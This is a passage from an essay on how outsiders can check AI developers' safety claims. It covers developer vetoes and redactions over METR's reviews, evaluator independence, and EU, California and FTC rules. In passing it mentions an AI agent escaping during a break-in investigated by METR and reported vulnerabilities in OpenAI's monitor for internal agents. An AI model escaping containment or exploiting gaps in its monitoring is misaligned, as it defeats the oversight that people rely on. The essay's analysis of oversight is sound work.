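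A hospital or regulator can check how often audits lead anyone to narrow a claim. If a hundred audits never have, either the suppliers are unusually careful or the auditors are not reading the records. A regulator could find out which by occasionally sending auditors a safety case with a planted fault, as the *BMJ* did with papers it sent to its reviewers. For example, it could attach the test results for version 1 to a claim about version 2, and count how many auditors wrongly write "match" in the first row.

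## What can outsiders conclude when they cannot see the evidence?

The hospital's auditor could compare the claim with the test records because the supplier handed them over. People outside an AI company usually have only a summary, so every safety argument they assess contains an extra bridging premise, that the summary describes the evidence fairly and leaves out nothing that matters.

A report can give outsiders a wrong impression of its evidence without anyone lying. Readers of Anthropic's February 2026 report could not have discovered that one of the 16 people surveyed never directly answered the main question. This became public because Anthropic gave METR the details and let METR publish them.

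### Who decides what readers see

A developer can publish its own summary without showing anyone the evidence. Or it can show the evidence to an outside reviewer and keep either a veto over what the reviewer publishes or just the right to redact confidential details.

| Arrangement | Example | What the developer controls | What readers have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's summary only | Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research | Everything | The developer's honesty and judgement |
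| Outside review with a veto | METR's October review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment | Whether the review appears, and what it contains | That the reviewer did not soften it, and that the developer did not block a worse one |
| Outside review with redactions | METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating | Which non-public evidence appears | The reviewer's judgement of the hidden evidence |

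AI developers have commonly held a veto over what outside assessors publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from contracts that require assessors to submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before they publish. OpenAI said it checks the work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contracts also make their own terms confidential, so readers might not have known about the approval rule if OpenAI hadn't published it.

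A developer that can veto what a reviewer publishes may still remove little. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had redacted: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of this had affected METR's conclusions. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

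A developer's veto over publication weakens the evidence from a favourable review more when readers don't know how many reviews there were. If there was only one, the developer would have published a favourable result with or without a veto. But suppose a developer with an unsafe model hires four reviewers, who each independently have a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. If all four must publish, readers will usually see at least three objections. There is a 59% chance that at least one reviewer approves the model, and a developer that can quietly block the other reviews can then show readers only approvals. A reviewer may also tone down a criticism to get it past the veto, which leaves no blocked review for anyone to discover.

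For its February to March 2026 assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR removed the companies' right to veto publication. They saw a draft a week before publication and could still redact non-public information about themselves. A company could also leave the project without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved any of that information for release. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also admitted that, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies, it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and had pushed back on redactions only when the stakes were fairly high.

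### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic is the best test so far of review with redactions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

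METR's access was unusually deep, but Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Midway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached a conclusion by then, so the public learned only that the check had not been done. A developer can limit what outsiders learn by narrowing the investigation as well as by redacting the results.

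Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

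METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in how efficiently Anthropic turns computing power into capability), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed. The effect differs from one finding to another:

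| METR's finding | What readers can examine | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before | The trend in benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and how the estimate changes under other assumptions | The intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI accounts for roughly 80% of the increase | METR's reasoning in outline, and some remarks by staff | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh other explanations |
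| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year | Little beyond the finding itself | The analysis of the bottlenecks |

An outsider can therefore question the first finding in detail. For example, METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate when it includes models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A reader who prefers one explanation can adjust the estimate accordingly, but outsiders cannot do the same for the finding about bottlenecks.

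METR explained that much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. If the evidence were a simple count of survey answers, readers would only need to trust METR to report it honestly. When evidence is open to interpretation, they also have to trust METR's judgement. Other experts might have judged differently, and METR's own team was not unanimous. Readers can reasonably accept METR's word about what it saw while being much less sure of what it inferred.

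In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published benchmarks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He may be right, since METR had seen everything and still estimated a factor of about two. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 was wide even with all the evidence, so the redacted material evidently did not resolve the question. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let people see the evidence without needing the company's permission.

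METR's access was useful even though it could not share most of what it saw. Because METR had read the private version of Anthropic's August report, it could conclude that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Reviewers are also more believable when they contradict the company that gave them access. That matters less here than it would if METR had found that Anthropic's safeguards had failed, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and some investors might welcome faster progress.

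### Publishing evidence before auditing claims

In September, before METR published its assessment, Cotra complained that companies' claims about risk were too imprecise to verify. She added that no company's public claims covered all the important questions about losing control of AI. She thought the field most needed far more concrete evidence about the risk and how companies manage it. Outside investigators should form hypotheses, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

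Cotra gives three reasons for publishing the evidence. Companies could copy one another's safety practices and find out whether they work, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. The public could also judge whether evaluators had been careless or too friendly, which nobody could tell from a verdict alone.

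Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. METR did not publish its prompts or code, but Cotra thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the events about as well as she can. METR's November assessment falls well short of that standard, probably because of its subject as much as the company involved. An account of how an AI agent escaped mostly helps other companies prevent escapes, whereas an account of how Anthropic improves its models so quickly would help them speed up too. Cotra's approach is therefore easiest to follow for incidents and safeguards, and hardest for the speed of AI research, which is the subject of one of Anthropic's own warning thresholds.

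Cotra is right that no auditor could confirm a claim such as "the risk is very low" just by checking it against records. But companies also make many narrower claims that someone can check now. METR checked Anthropic's description of its staff survey and found mistakes. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified this. Whether a patch works is a precise question that an auditor could answer without a mature science of AI risk.

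Verification is also the only option for evidence that nobody can safely publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Few people would want a company to publish a working method for getting past its safeguards against biological weapons, but an outside expert could still try the method and report whether it worked.

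The commercial reason for redaction deserves more suspicion because the company profits from the secrecy and also decides what counts as sensitive. Secrecy does serve some public interest, since publishing a faster way to train models could speed up the race that worries METR. But almost any good evidence about acceleration would reveal something about its causes, so the commercial reason could justify redacting nearly all of it. This reason should also weaken over time, as competitors make the same discoveries. The contract extracts that OpenAI published include a clause that ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. A developer could similarly promise to release redacted evidence after a fixed period, which would at least let outsiders check later whether the reviewer had judged it well.

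Sharing evidence with a reviewer also carries risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March, and in May tried but failed to reach internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

### How independent is an embedded evaluator?

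In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Chan and Huamani report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also supported the idea of giving evaluators this kind of access. An evaluator inside the company can find evidence the company would not have thought to send, but it works alongside the people it is judging and can stay only as long as the company allows.

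Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions fairly well. It takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the result, but an assessor who hopes for another contract could still have a reason to be lenient.

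Operational independence is harder for METR to claim, because it can't assess a company's internal research unless the company gives it access. METR acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A reader commenting on its earlier four-company assessment objected that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

People also move between evaluators and developers. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The precaution was sensible, but outsiders can't check how well it worked because much of the evidence remains redacted.

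Confidentiality can make such internal checks harder. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of sensitivity, and only the researchers directly involved may see the details of unreleased models. The rule protects developers' secrets, but it also prevents most of METR's staff from checking a conclusion that rests on those details. Even Cotra had seen only the public version when she judged that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

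None of this shows that METR misjudged anything, and it has repeatedly published findings unfavorable to companies. But outsiders see only the criticisms that METR decided to make. A second evaluator with the same access and a different source of funding would be a better safeguard than METR's reputation, especially if neither saw the other's conclusions before writing its own. A legal right of access would help more, because the evaluator would no longer need to stay on good terms with the company.

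### What the law requires

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to give the EU's AI Office a report, similar to a safety case, on each of their most capable models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. To meet the second requirement properly, a company would have to write down many of its bridging premises. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

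The public gets much less information than the AI Office does. Under the code, companies publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. European officials with enough staff and expertise may therefore be able to check an argument that other readers must take on trust.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets a developer redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security from the documents it must publish. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

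Such a rule is hard to enforce without access to the evidence. A court might well find Anthropic's claim of "not yet by a factor of 2" reasonable, for example, because it matched the company's best estimate. But only someone who had read the private report could know how much doubt the claim left out.

US federal consumer protection law may apply to safety claims. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that on 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The agency told CBS News that the investigation had opened in the summer. The New York Post reported that the FTC was drafting civil investigative demands, which can require documents from companies and testimony from executives. By 7 October, Brinsa had seen no report that the FTC had sent them. The agency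 had not said whether it was looking for deception, unfair practices or both, and an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

Under the FTC's test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it matters to consumers and is likely to mislead a reasonable one. FTC policy also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A claim made without adequate evidence can therefore break the rule even if it later proves true. METR's complaint about Anthropic's February report was similar, but a technical report on catastrophic risk is much less clearly a statement to consumers than an advertisement is. Brinsa suggests that a sales presentation promising business customers that AI agents run in "contained" environments might qualify.

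Companies could also say less if they are liable for what they say. A developer that publishes a detailed argument gives investigators more to test than one that publishes a few scores, unless the law requires both to explain themselves. The FTC's plan to request information from METR could also weaken outside reviews. A company that expects a regulator to read its evaluator's files has a reason to show the evaluator less, at least while outside review is voluntary.
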